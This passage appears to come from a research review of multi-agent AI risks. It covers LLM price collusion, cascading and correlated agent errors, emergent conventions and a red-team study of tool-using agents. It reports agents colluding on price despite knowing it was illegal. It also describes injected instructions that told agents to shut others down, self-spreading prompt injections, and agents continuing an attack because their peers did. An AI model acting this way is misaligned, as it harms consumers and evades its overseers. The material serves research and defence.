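The warning more than halved the effect of the profit prompt but left most runs above the Nash price. Hidden damages almost eliminated the effect. Replacing the profit prompt with the undercutting prompt worked better than either, although the undercutting prompt contains no prohibition. With GPT-4, however, the same replacement left prices about halfway to the joint-profit level. A firm has little reason to choose wording that lowers its profits, and a regulator could hardly approve every phrase in every seller's prompt.

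In *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit from instructions. They used Lin and colleagues' market of two firms and two goods, tested six pairs of models (three identical and three mixed), and ran each condition 90 times. Half of the runs without any rules ended in severe collusion. A fixed written ban in the agents' prompts did not reliably reduce collusion.

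The alternative was a "governance graph", a public document that lists the states a firm can be in, the evidence that moves it from one to another, the penalties, and how a firm returns to good standing. One program checks the firms' public results for signs of collusion and opens a case if it finds any. Another applies only the penalties that the document allows and records each step in a log that nobody can alter. The system does not override the agents' decisions, but the agents know that dividing the market is likely to cost them money. Severe collusion fell to 5 of 90 runs (5.6%).

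Part of this success may come from measuring the outcome with the same kind of evidence that triggers the penalties. Agents that learned to avoid producing that evidence would look less collusive even if they found another way to keep prices high. An independent measure, such as how much buyers paid, would be a useful check.

It is hard to tell why a ban failed here when Garra's warning had some effect, because the games, models and wording all differed. Both results fit what happened with Fable 5, which recognised price-fixing as illegal and did it anyway. An agent whose main instruction is to make money has a reason to find a way around a ban, and a penalty removes that reason. Instructions can lower prices, but nobody has yet shown that a ban alone reliably brings them down to the competitive level.

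The stronger remedies are harder to apply outside a simulation. Garra's regulator knows the Nash price exactly, while a real authority would have to estimate it from cost and demand data that firms keep private. The governance graph needs an authority that can monitor and fine every seller. Adding a new seller requires no such authority, and even one that set its prices at random pushed both agents' prices below the competitive level. But Garra points out that this remedy works partly through ordinary competition, and a regulator cannot easily create a competitor in every market where agents set prices.

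## Errors that spread and errors that many agents share

Sellers' agents that keep prices high behave alike because each gains from it. Agents can also behave alike by mistake. Suppose 100 firms each have an agent looking after their website, and on the same morning 70 of the agents delete their site's copy of the same file. Perhaps one agent wrote on a shared forum that the file was dangerous, and the others acted on the post. Or perhaps the agents had no contact but run on the same model, which misread a new warning message the same way each time.

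Closing the forum early would have saved most of the websites if the mistake spread through it (a cascade), but would have changed nothing if each agent made the mistake alone (a correlated failure). An investigator can tell which happened by showing the warning message to copies of the agents that can't communicate. If the copies delete the file just as often, the forum did not cause the mistake.

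### When an error dies out and when it takes off

Suppose k other agents read each message that an agent sends, and each reader adopts an error in it with probability p. An agent with the error then passes it on to

R = k × p

others on average. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infectious diseases. If three agents read each message and each adopts the error 25% of the time, R is 0.75. The first agent passes the error to 0.75 others on average, those pass it to 0.75² more, and so on. The total is

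1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents,

whether the population has a hundred members or a million.

If five agents read each message, R is 1.25 and the sum has no limit, so the error can spread until it runs short of new readers. It may still die out early. With five readers, there is a 24% chance that none of them adopts the error from the first agent, and about a 55% chance that it dies out at some point before it becomes common. If it does take off in a large population where each agent passes it on once to randomly chosen readers, the share z of agents that end up with it satisfies

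z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

| R | Share of agents reached if the error takes off |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | Close to zero (4 agents on average) |
| 1.25 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

The cascade reaches more than half of the agents only if R is above about 1.39. But agents often repeat themselves, and if each one sends the message twice, to five new readers each time, R doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 and the error reaches 89% of agents. Shared files and forums can raise R even more because they make k, the number of readers, very large. On a forum with 200 readers, R is above 1 if more than one of them, on average, adopts the error.

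Agents may also drop an error after a while. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) includes this in a model of teams of language-model agents. In each round, an agent with the error passes it to each neighbour with probability β and drops it with probability δ. The error grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who hears from whom). If every agent hears from k others, ρ(A) is simply k. An agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average, so the condition amounts to R > 1 with R = kβ/δ. The model closely matched how errors spread in several team layouts. They quickly reached everyone in teams with a central agent and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. Two different formulas for how agents pick up errors fitted about equally well, however, so the match is weak evidence about why agents accept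 them.

These calculations assume that each reader decides independently, which may be wrong for copies of one model. Suppose p is 25% because all copies accept the same quarter of false messages and reject the rest. With three readers per message, R is still 0.75 on average, but one false message in four reaches every agent that messages can reach. Tests that measure only the average p would not detect this.

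### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) is the best account of errors passing between agents with real tools. The study used six agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine, used email and the chat service Discord, and could rewrite its own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes 11 cases in which something went wrong and some attacks that failed.

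In one case, a researcher told Ash and Flux, two agents the researcher did not own, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens and designing a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

This was a loop rather than a cascade, since both agents were following an instruction and no other agent joined in. It also used few tokens. Anthropic's swarm of bug-hunting agents used 27 million, about 450 times as many. The loop is worrying because a stranger could start it at the owners' expense and neither agent stopped it. Shapira and colleagues had tried to create the loop because of an earlier incident, in which an owner panicked at an apparently endless exchange and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the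 agents every few messages.

Another case came closer to a cascade. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash kept a link in its memory to the online file containing the text, which the researcher could edit. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, so it sent Flux a manipulative email. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash shared the link and explained the rules without being told to. The harmful instructions therefore reached other agents, but no agent is reported to have adopted them or shut down.

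After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner falsely told it that a man was threatening to harm people and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed all its contacts, and within minutes several of them asked the researchers about it. In the model's terms, k was large, but most of the recipients were people, who checked before passing anything on.

A researcher tried to start a self-spreading attack by having an agent publish a fake system update on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The update contained encoded instructions for any agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside address and post a false warning that a server was about to be wiped. The agent decoded the text, recognised the attack and refused to publish the update. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

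The agent probably refused because the fake update was recognisable as an attack. The constitution started as an ordinary joint project and became harmful only after Ash had come to rely on it. A filter that checks a text only when an agent first reads it would miss such an attack. The filter would have to recheck the file whenever it changed.

The agents also passed on useful information. One told another that a researcher had manipulated it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Cutting the links between agents would also stop such warnings.

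Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often failures occur, since one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. People started most of the agents' actions. The study had six agents and did not count exposures, so nobody can work out R from its cases. The cases show that an agent can pass on harmful instructions, but not that the instructions would keep spreading from agent to agent.

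### Whether agents believe one another

The probability p depends partly on how readily agents trust what others tell them. Anthropic tested this by having a Claude model make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out because a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

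Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to an ideal player that detects every lie.

This suggests that p is falling for errors that an agent can check against other sources. But three of the four scouts were honest. If three had repeated the same false report, the rule that ignores a contradicted scout would have excluded the honest one. Agents that run on the same model or copy from one another could easily repeat the same error, and more sources would then provide no extra protection.

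Making agents more suspicious of every claim also won't solve the problem. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, most groups did badly partly because members gave too little weight to a fact that only one of them knew. An agent that rejects every claim no other agent supports will reject some that are true and important.

Attackers can also write text that spreads by itself. A prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads, such as a web page, to get the agent to follow it as an instruction. If the text includes an instruction to copy the injection into outgoing messages, every agent that follows it spreads it further. Anderson traces research on self-spreading prompts back to at least Lee and Tiwari's 2024 work.

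Anderson summarises two 2026 papers on how misaligned ideas and behaviour spread between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the risk easy to mitigate at present. Weckbecker and colleagues studied hidden associations that pass between agents without any openly harmful message, and Anderson expects these to be much harder to filter or monitor.

The two findings are compatible because a filter can lower p only for content it detects. Anderson also suggests that the reassuring result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would arise and spread among agents on their own. An idea that researchers write for a test may be less persuasive than one that has already persisted through many exchanges. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were taking part.

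### Checks that stop errors

Connections between agents can catch errors as well as spread them. Kim and colleagues' figures for "error amplification" are easy to misread on this point. They report a factor of 17.2 for teams whose agents work separately, 7.8 for teams that debate as equals, 5.1 for teams with a lead agent and some discussion between members, and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent and no such discussion.

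The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures create. It can't mean that such teams failed 17 times as often, because single agents already failed at 53% of the tasks. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Teams of separate agents, for instance, failed 63% of the time, 1.18 times the rate of single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the teams' other features, such as their efficiency, the amplification factor did not significantly predict how well they did.

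The teams with the highest factor also could not spread errors, because their members never communicated. Nothing compared their outputs either, so the high figure reflects a lack of checking.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple bound for this situation. If n agents each do one part of a job and each makes an error with probability p, and one uncorrected error spoils the result, the job fails with probability

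1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n × p.

Splitting the job among n agents thus multiplies the failure rate by at most n. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, but the teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had at most four. If a lead agent catches a share d of the errors, each agent's error rate falls from p to p × (1 − d). With four agents and p at 5%, the job fails 18.5% of the time without checks. If the lead agent catches three-quarters of the errors, the job fails 4.9% of the time, about as often as a single agent fails on one part.

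The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the lead agent is equally likely to catch any of them. A lead agent that runs on the same model as its workers may miss the errors they tend to make.

Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members checked one another's work, or had a lead agent do it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The rate of failures to use a fact that had already come up was 24.1% in teams of separate agents, 11.2% in debating teams and 8.3% in teams with a lead agent.

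Calculation errors were an exception. They were most common in teams that combined a lead agent with discussion between members, at 26.4%, compared with 18.3% both in debating teams and in teams with only a lead agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher rate to rounding errors that passed from one agent to the next. Connections between agents are probably most dangerous when agents reuse a result without recalculating it, as with the invented contact list, where agents took an empty file as evidence of lost data.

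### The same mistake without any contact

For correlated failures, the important quantity is how strongly the agents' mistakes go together. Suppose 100 agents do the same job and each fails 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, five fail on average, and the number is usually between one and nine. With pairwise correlation ρ (0 if failures are independent, 1 if all agents always fail together), the variance of the share that fails is

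(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²,

where N is the number of agents and σ² is the variance for one agent, here 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use this formula to explain why adding agents does not always reduce risk. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same.

| Agents | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.5 |
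|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 15.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 15.4 points |

A correlation of 0.5 could mean, for example, that on 95% of days one or two of the 100 agents fail, and on the other 5% about 72 fail. A developer who tests one agent at a time would still measure a 5% failure rate for both columns. A firm with enough staff to correct nine mistakes a day would cope well with independent failures, but correlated failures would overwhelm it on one day in 20.

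Copies of a model often make the same choices, as the 18 Anthropic agents with identically named branches did. When the company asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, Anthropic told a swarm to work together while each agent created something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems that they could have warned one another about.

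Two other examples from Anthropic are harder to classify. The agents that flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests shared a model. But flooding may also be each agent's best response when the others do it, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so agents on different models could have done the same. The agents that all defected at once in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could communicate, so they may have chosen that strategy together. Rerunning both tests with mixed models, and the second without communication, would help separate these explanations.

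Different models share some mistakes too. Ross and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and others that compared more than 350 language models and found about 60% agreement on incorrect answers. They also cite a 2021 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than any alternative a single user could choose. For example, if every employer screens applicants with the same excellent program, an applicant it wrongly rejects gets no interview anywhere.

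### Traders that read the same commentary

Ross and colleagues tested whether more capable models behave more alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the asset's value, price trend, volatility and analysts' views, and averaged each model's action over five tries. They then removed the part of each action explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and measured how strongly the remainders correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models.

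Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. On average, the shared part accounted for about half of the variance in a single model's remainder, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

The correlated remainders are not necessarily mistakes, because they include each model's reaction to price trends and analysts' views, and two competent traders may sensibly react to these in the same way. The 21 pairs also provide less statistical evidence than 21 independent pairs would, since each model appears in six of them.

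Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were language-model agents, all running the same model, that saw a slightly noisy signal of the true value. The rest were "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. As agents replaced more of the noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value, because when agents agree on a correct signal, their trades quickly correct any mispricing.

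This reversed when every agent received the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. With only agents in the market, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Among orders that could move the price, 68% from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved it towards the true value, compared with 100% for all three models under neutral commentary.

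The agents did not persuade one another, so this was a correlated failure. The order of the three models fits the claim that better models can make a market riskier, since Sonnet 4.6 is the most capable and Gemini 2.0 Flash probably the least. But the comparison covers only three models, and Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. The comments also contained an instruction, which models that are better at following instructions may have obeyed more closely. The agents in each market shared both a model and a source of information. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers would have to run mixed models on the same comments and one model on different comments.

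Markets had this problem before language models. Ross and colleagues mention the 2010 flash crash as an example of programs with similar rules acting in step. Trading programs worsened that crash but did not start it, so it is better evidence that similar programs can amplify a shock than that they can cause one.

The crash also had features of a cascade. Each program's sales changed the market price that all the others read, so the price acted like a message with a very large k. A pause in trading can stop this kind of transmission, but it doesn't make the programs' rules any less similar.

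### Remedies for one that do little for the other

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve staff writing in their own names, mathematically analyze a fleet of agents that run on the same model and depend on one another. Dividing the fleet into segments makes it harder for a fault to spread from agent to agent, but it doesn't help with a fault in the shared model, which affects every segment at once. A company can lower the risk from a shared fault only by preventing the harmful action in advance, for example by not giving agents permission to delete files, or by depending less on one model.

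They add that dividing agents into segments may not stop a cascade if the agents can still persuade one another through another route, such as a public forum that agents on separate networks both read. Attackers also have a reason to prefer a fleet whose agents share a model, because one successful attack may work on all of them.

The monograph is preliminary theory, and its numbers are illustrative. Its strongest claim, that no amount of monitoring can protect against irreversible harm, follows from an assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept an irreversible action. In practice, a system could hold such actions until a person approves them. But that rule is itself a form of prevention, so it supports the monograph's advice more than it contradicts it.

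Ross and colleagues show why using different models only partly reduces the correlation between agents. They split the variation in agents' behaviour into parts due to the model family, to surroundings all the agents share, such as the same news, and to each individual agent. If these account for 30%, 20% and 50% of the variation, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. If a firm then divides its 100 agents equally among four families instead of using one, the standard deviation of the share that fails falls from 15.5 points to 11.5. Even with 100 different families, it would still be 9.9 points. Giving agents different sources of information would reduce the remaining correlation, which comes from their shared surroundings.

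The same problem affects agents that monitor others. Anderson recommends always running a monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. Even then, the monitor may fall for the same trick if it reads the same web page or shared codebase as those agents.

Measures against correlated failures can also make cascades more likely. Anthropic suggests that a central forum, where agents agree on good practice, might prevent failures like the flooded job queue. Agents could use it to take turns or choose different projects. But every agent would read the forum, so an error could spread through the whole population even if only a small share of readers believed it. Operators could limit this risk by letting agents use the forum only to reserve slots or names, in a fixed format that leaves no room for advice.

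## Conventions and norms that arise between agents

Agents can use a shared forum to set a rule for naming branches or taking turns at a job queue. They can also arrive at a common rule by interacting with one another, without anyone proposing it.

A convention is one of several equally workable ways of acting that members of a group follow because the others do. For example, agents follow a convention if they begin every commit message with a ticket number to match the messages already in the project. The convention becomes a norm when there is also pressure to comply, as when reviewing agents start to reject messages without a ticket number.

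Agents can also behave alike without following a convention. The 18 Anthropic agents that chose the same branch name probably each picked the name they would have picked alone. Agents that follow a convention would change their behavior if the others changed theirs.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by running the same group several times from the same starting point.

| How agents choose | Within one run | Across reruns |
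|---|---|---|
| Each follows the model's default | Nearly all agree | The same option wins every time |
| Each picks at random | They split | They split every time |
| Each adapts to the others | Nearly all agree | Different options win |

Ten reruns are usually enough if there are two options. If both were equally likely to win, the same one would win all ten only about once in 500 times.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* that groups of agents consistently settled on A when they could choose any letter of the alphabet. Individual agents already strongly preferred A before they interacted with others.

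### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. In the simplest version, each agent keeps a list of words for one object, initially empty. Two agents then meet at random, one as speaker and the other as listener.

1. The speaker picks a word at random from its list and says it. If the list is empty, it invents a word.
2. If the listener does not have the word, it adds the word to its list.
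3. If the listener has the word, both agents delete all their other words.

Here is one possible run with four agents.

| Meeting | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent 1 invents Q and says it to agent 2 | Q | Q | – | – |
| 2. Agent 3 invents M and says it to agent 4 | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3. Agent 1 says Q to agent 3 | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| 4. Agent 4 says M to agent 2 | Q | Q, M | M, Q | M |
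| 5. Agent 3 says M to agent 2 | Q | M | M | M |
| 6. Agent 4 says M to agent 1 | Q, M | M | M | M |
| 7. Agent 2 says M to agent 1 | M | M | M | M |

In the fifth meeting, agent 3 could just as easily have said Q. Agents 1, 2 and 3 would then have had only Q, and the group would probably have settled on it. No agent needs to know what the whole group is doing, because the rules apply only to pairs.

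### Groups of language models

In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery and colleagues had language models play a version of this game. Agents meet in random pairs and name a letter at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five meetings. The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention the larger group.

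Most groups had 24 agents and a choice of ten letters. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), with one model per group. With all four models, groups came to use a single letter. All but the Llama 2 groups did so by round 15. That is about 30 meetings per agent if a round has 24 meetings, as in the team's later work. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds.

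The researchers then offered only Q and M and ran 40 groups per model. Claude groups settled on M in 26 runs and on Q in 14, so they pass the rerun test. Llama 2 groups chose M in 36 runs and Q in four. Llama 3 and 3.1 groups chose M every time, although single agents without a history had picked the two letters about equally often. The researchers call this collective bias. The bias is clear for the Llama models but less so for Claude, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve.

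The bias comes from how agents react to their history. After one meeting, Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated their letter if it had matched and switched if it had not. After two mismatches in a row, an agent that had last seen M switched to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had last seen Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. This difference grows as more experienced agents pass their preference on to others.

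Testing one agent can therefore reveal the bias, if the test includes histories of earlier meetings. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured how likely GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B were to choose each of two words after every possible history of up to five meetings, 1,365 in all. They then simulated groups from these probabilities, and the results closely matched those from groups of live models. With ten words there would be more than ten billion histories, so a developer could not test them all.

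The words came from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Groups of 24 agents based on QwQ and Phi-4 tended to settle on "her" over "his", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama tended to settle on "his", although the individual models started with nearly identical preferences. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

### When every rerun gives the same answer

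Flint and colleagues also found that larger groups are more predictable. Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 63% of the time at the smallest group size shown and 100% of the time at the largest. Above a certain size, all groups that reach agreement choose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

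In the rerun test, a large group of agents that adapt to one another can look exactly like a group that follows a default. A second test starts every agent in a group on the letter the group doesn't normally choose. Fresh Llama 3 groups always chose M, but groups that started on Q stayed on Q, so either letter could be a convention for them. Llama 3.1 groups drifted from Q to M without outside pressure, so for them M is more like a default that appears only after the agents have interacted.

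*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) varied which agents could meet, using the same recorded probabilities to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When any agent could meet any other, GPT-4o groups settled on "she" over "he" in at least 95% of runs. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs in the smallest networks and all runs in the largest. Such reversals were rare: in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs under all conditions.

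Large groups of Llama agents in which any agent could meet any other remained split between "young" and "old". They always reached agreement when each agent had four fixed neighbours, but not when the simulation kept reshuffling the neighbours. Lasting contacts therefore seem to help agents build local agreement that can spread. These results are evidence against the forecast that agents meeting in pairs will always settle on one way of acting.

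Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show another way the network matters. Their agents, which ran on the small model Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but if 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Using these probabilities, the researchers could predict how posts spread among 1,000 agents. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed. Each decision in this experiment depended only on one short prompt, so agents with memories and other tasks would be harder to predict.

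### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents in the original study developed conventions spontaneously. They point out that the experiment's code keeps only the last word that matched, which makes another match more likely. They also argue that the models may be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. To check, they gave the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

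Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the code follows a standard rule of the naming game. They add that the rule explains agreement within a pair, but not how pairs that agreed on different words end up sharing one. Their later simulations give a stronger answer, because most groups still converged when agents chose based only on their last five meetings and could always use either word.

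To address the second objection, the researchers asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every model answered one player. If the agents had followed the advice to stay with the first match forever, different pairs would have become stuck on different words. The researchers also argue that agents following a memorised script would not give up an established word when a minority pushed another one, but their agents did.

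That last argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent that knows it should match its partners will also switch once enough of them use another word. Training may well have taught the models this rule, which would make their agreement less surprising. But the rule doesn't determine whether Q or M should win, and the models differed on this. Where the rule came from hardly matters to anyone deploying agents, since deployed agents have the same kind of training, but it matters more to researchers who want to use such groups as stand-ins for people.

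### Overturning a convention with a committed minority

In a simple model, committed agents always say the word Q, while ordinary agents start with M and then say whichever word most of their last five partners used. If 10% of the group is committed, an ordinary agent hears Q at least three times in five meetings less than 1% of the time, so Q hardly spreads. If 25% are committed, about 10% of ordinary agents hear Q that often and start saying it, which raises Q's share of the group to about 33%. At that share, about 20% of ordinary agents say Q, and the increase continues until everyone does. The tipping point in this model is about 17% committed agents.

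Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the tipping point by giving every agent a history of agreement on one letter, then adding agents committed to the other.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |

Experiments with people have found that a minority of about 25% can overturn a convention, and theoretical models put the threshold between 10% and 40%. The agents' thresholds range from 0% to 67%, so the figure for people is a poor guide to any particular language model. For most models, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if the group switched within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

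A minority's position in the network also affects how large it must be to succeed. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents in a network with a few highly connected hubs. At the median, a minority needed 2.6% of all agents if its members occupied the hubs, 16% if they were scattered at random, and 35% if they were the least connected. The averages were 9%, 21% and 37%, so in some cases a minority at the hubs had to be much larger than the median. All four models in these simulations date from 2024 or early 2025.

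An attacker can use committed agents without hacking anything or sending a harmful message. Each agent keeps using its preferred word, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions would find nothing.

### Cooperation across generations

In the naming game, no agent gains by breaking a convention that everyone follows. Norms of cooperation are harder to keep because an agent can gain by breaking them.

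*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests such norms in an early selection experiment. Agents start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs, in which one agent is the donor and the other receives twice what the donor gives up. Because partners keep changing, donors benefit from giving only if later donors favour agents that have been generous. Each donor sees information about the recipient's reputation, so the group can develop a norm of giving to those who give. At the end of each game, the best-scoring half survive, and new agents write their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors.

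*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that in an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, cooperation rose among Claude agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably improve among Gemini 1.5 agents. Vallinder and Hughes could not tell whether selection had caused the changes. If Claude tends to make a strategy slightly more generous whenever it rewrites one, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. The 2026 study therefore adds a control group without selection.

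Newer models also cooperate more with partners that have a good reputation. But agents in the tests that found this did not pass advice from one generation to the next, so the results cannot show whether the 2024 differences between model families persist.

### Punishing those who break a norm

People often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders, even at a cost to themselves. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents played a public goods game in which they could pay to fine one another after seeing everyone's contributions. Fines sustained contributions in the human experiment that the study copies, but they slightly reduced the agents' final contributions at every model size tested.

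The agents often fined the wrong players, since those who contributed more also received more fines. People sometimes punish generous players in revenge for earlier fines, but in the models where this pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been fined. An agent that loses points for contributing has reason to contribute less, so such fines weaken the norm they are supposed to protect.

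Agents may also avoid groups that enforce norms. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join either a group that punished free-riders or one that did not. Reasoning models consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group that punished free-riders and cooperated.

Agents can sometimes organise their own enforcement. *PAVE* also describes a version of the GovSim fishing test in which GPT-4 agents voted on policies and elected a leader. These groups survived longer and did better than groups without a leader. In Borah's test, a "king" that could take everything left in the pool usually caused the pool to collapse. The two tests differ in many ways, but a leader chosen to make rules is probably safer than one that can take as much as it wants.

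### Who benefits and who pays

Some conventions help the group without harming anyone else. If agents working in a codebase settle on the rule that the first to open a file finishes it, they avoid conflicting edits and their owners get working code sooner. A price floor also benefits the sellers that keep to it, but their customers pay higher prices.

A convention can harm outsiders even if no agent intends it. Suppose ten agents that share a job queue settle on taking turns in alphabetical order and skip any name they don't know. The ten benefit because they stop flooding the queue. But an eleventh agent, sent by another firm, never gets a turn, and to its owner, the server just seems slow.

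The stereotype words raise a similar concern because agents in the game earn the same whether they agree on "his" or "her". If agents that write about job applicants settled on "his" for anyone whose gender they did not know, they would coordinate perfectly but harm the applicants. A developer who tested one agent before it had interacted with others might find no preference.

A harmful convention can be hard for agents to leave, because an agent that changes alone stops matching the others. An operator can replace the convention the way an attacker would, by placing agents committed to a better one where they reach the most others. This is easy in an orchestrated system, where the lead agent is usually the hub and the operator writes its prompt. In a population with many owners, someone would first have to find out which agents talk to which, and then get the owners to agree on a better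 convention.

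## Groups that do what no single agent was set to do

A group that settles on one letter in a naming game shares a habit but has no goal beyond matching. Emergent agency is the stronger claim that a group has aims or abilities that no member has.

The usual comparison with a single agent given the same information and budget can also reveal a group ability. Aims are harder to test because a group has no prompt to read. An aim would seem to belong to the group if members give up their own tasks for it and it survives when the members change. In a car company, for example, employees give up weekends for a launch that won't raise their pay, and the company keeps building cars after its founders have left.

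Both signs can mislead. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by abandoning its task, and newcomers may share their predecessors' aim only because someone gave them the same task. The evidence is strongest when the agent had much to lose and the newcomers arrived with different tasks.

### More of the same work, or something new

In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while separate agents found 21. The swarm gained mainly from its freedom to search more of the code, rather than from a group ability. In the code that both searched, the swarm and the separate agents had a similar cost per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the separate agents found nine that the swarm missed.

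The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw, though nobody had prescribed this. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in future. The experiment can't show that it already does, because no single agent had both the swarm's token budget and its freedom to search everywhere. The model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

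Anderson suspects that real attacks gain more from cooperation than this search did, because many agents can do more before the defenders react. A group of agents may also do what each member would refuse. He cites the hacking group GTG-1002, which used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and assign them to other Claude agents. People chose the goal in that case, so it is evidence only of what a group of agents can do.

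### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about group aims comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

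OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In an estimated 30–40% of the programs, the flaw could not be used to retrieve the flag, which the test's designers had not intended.

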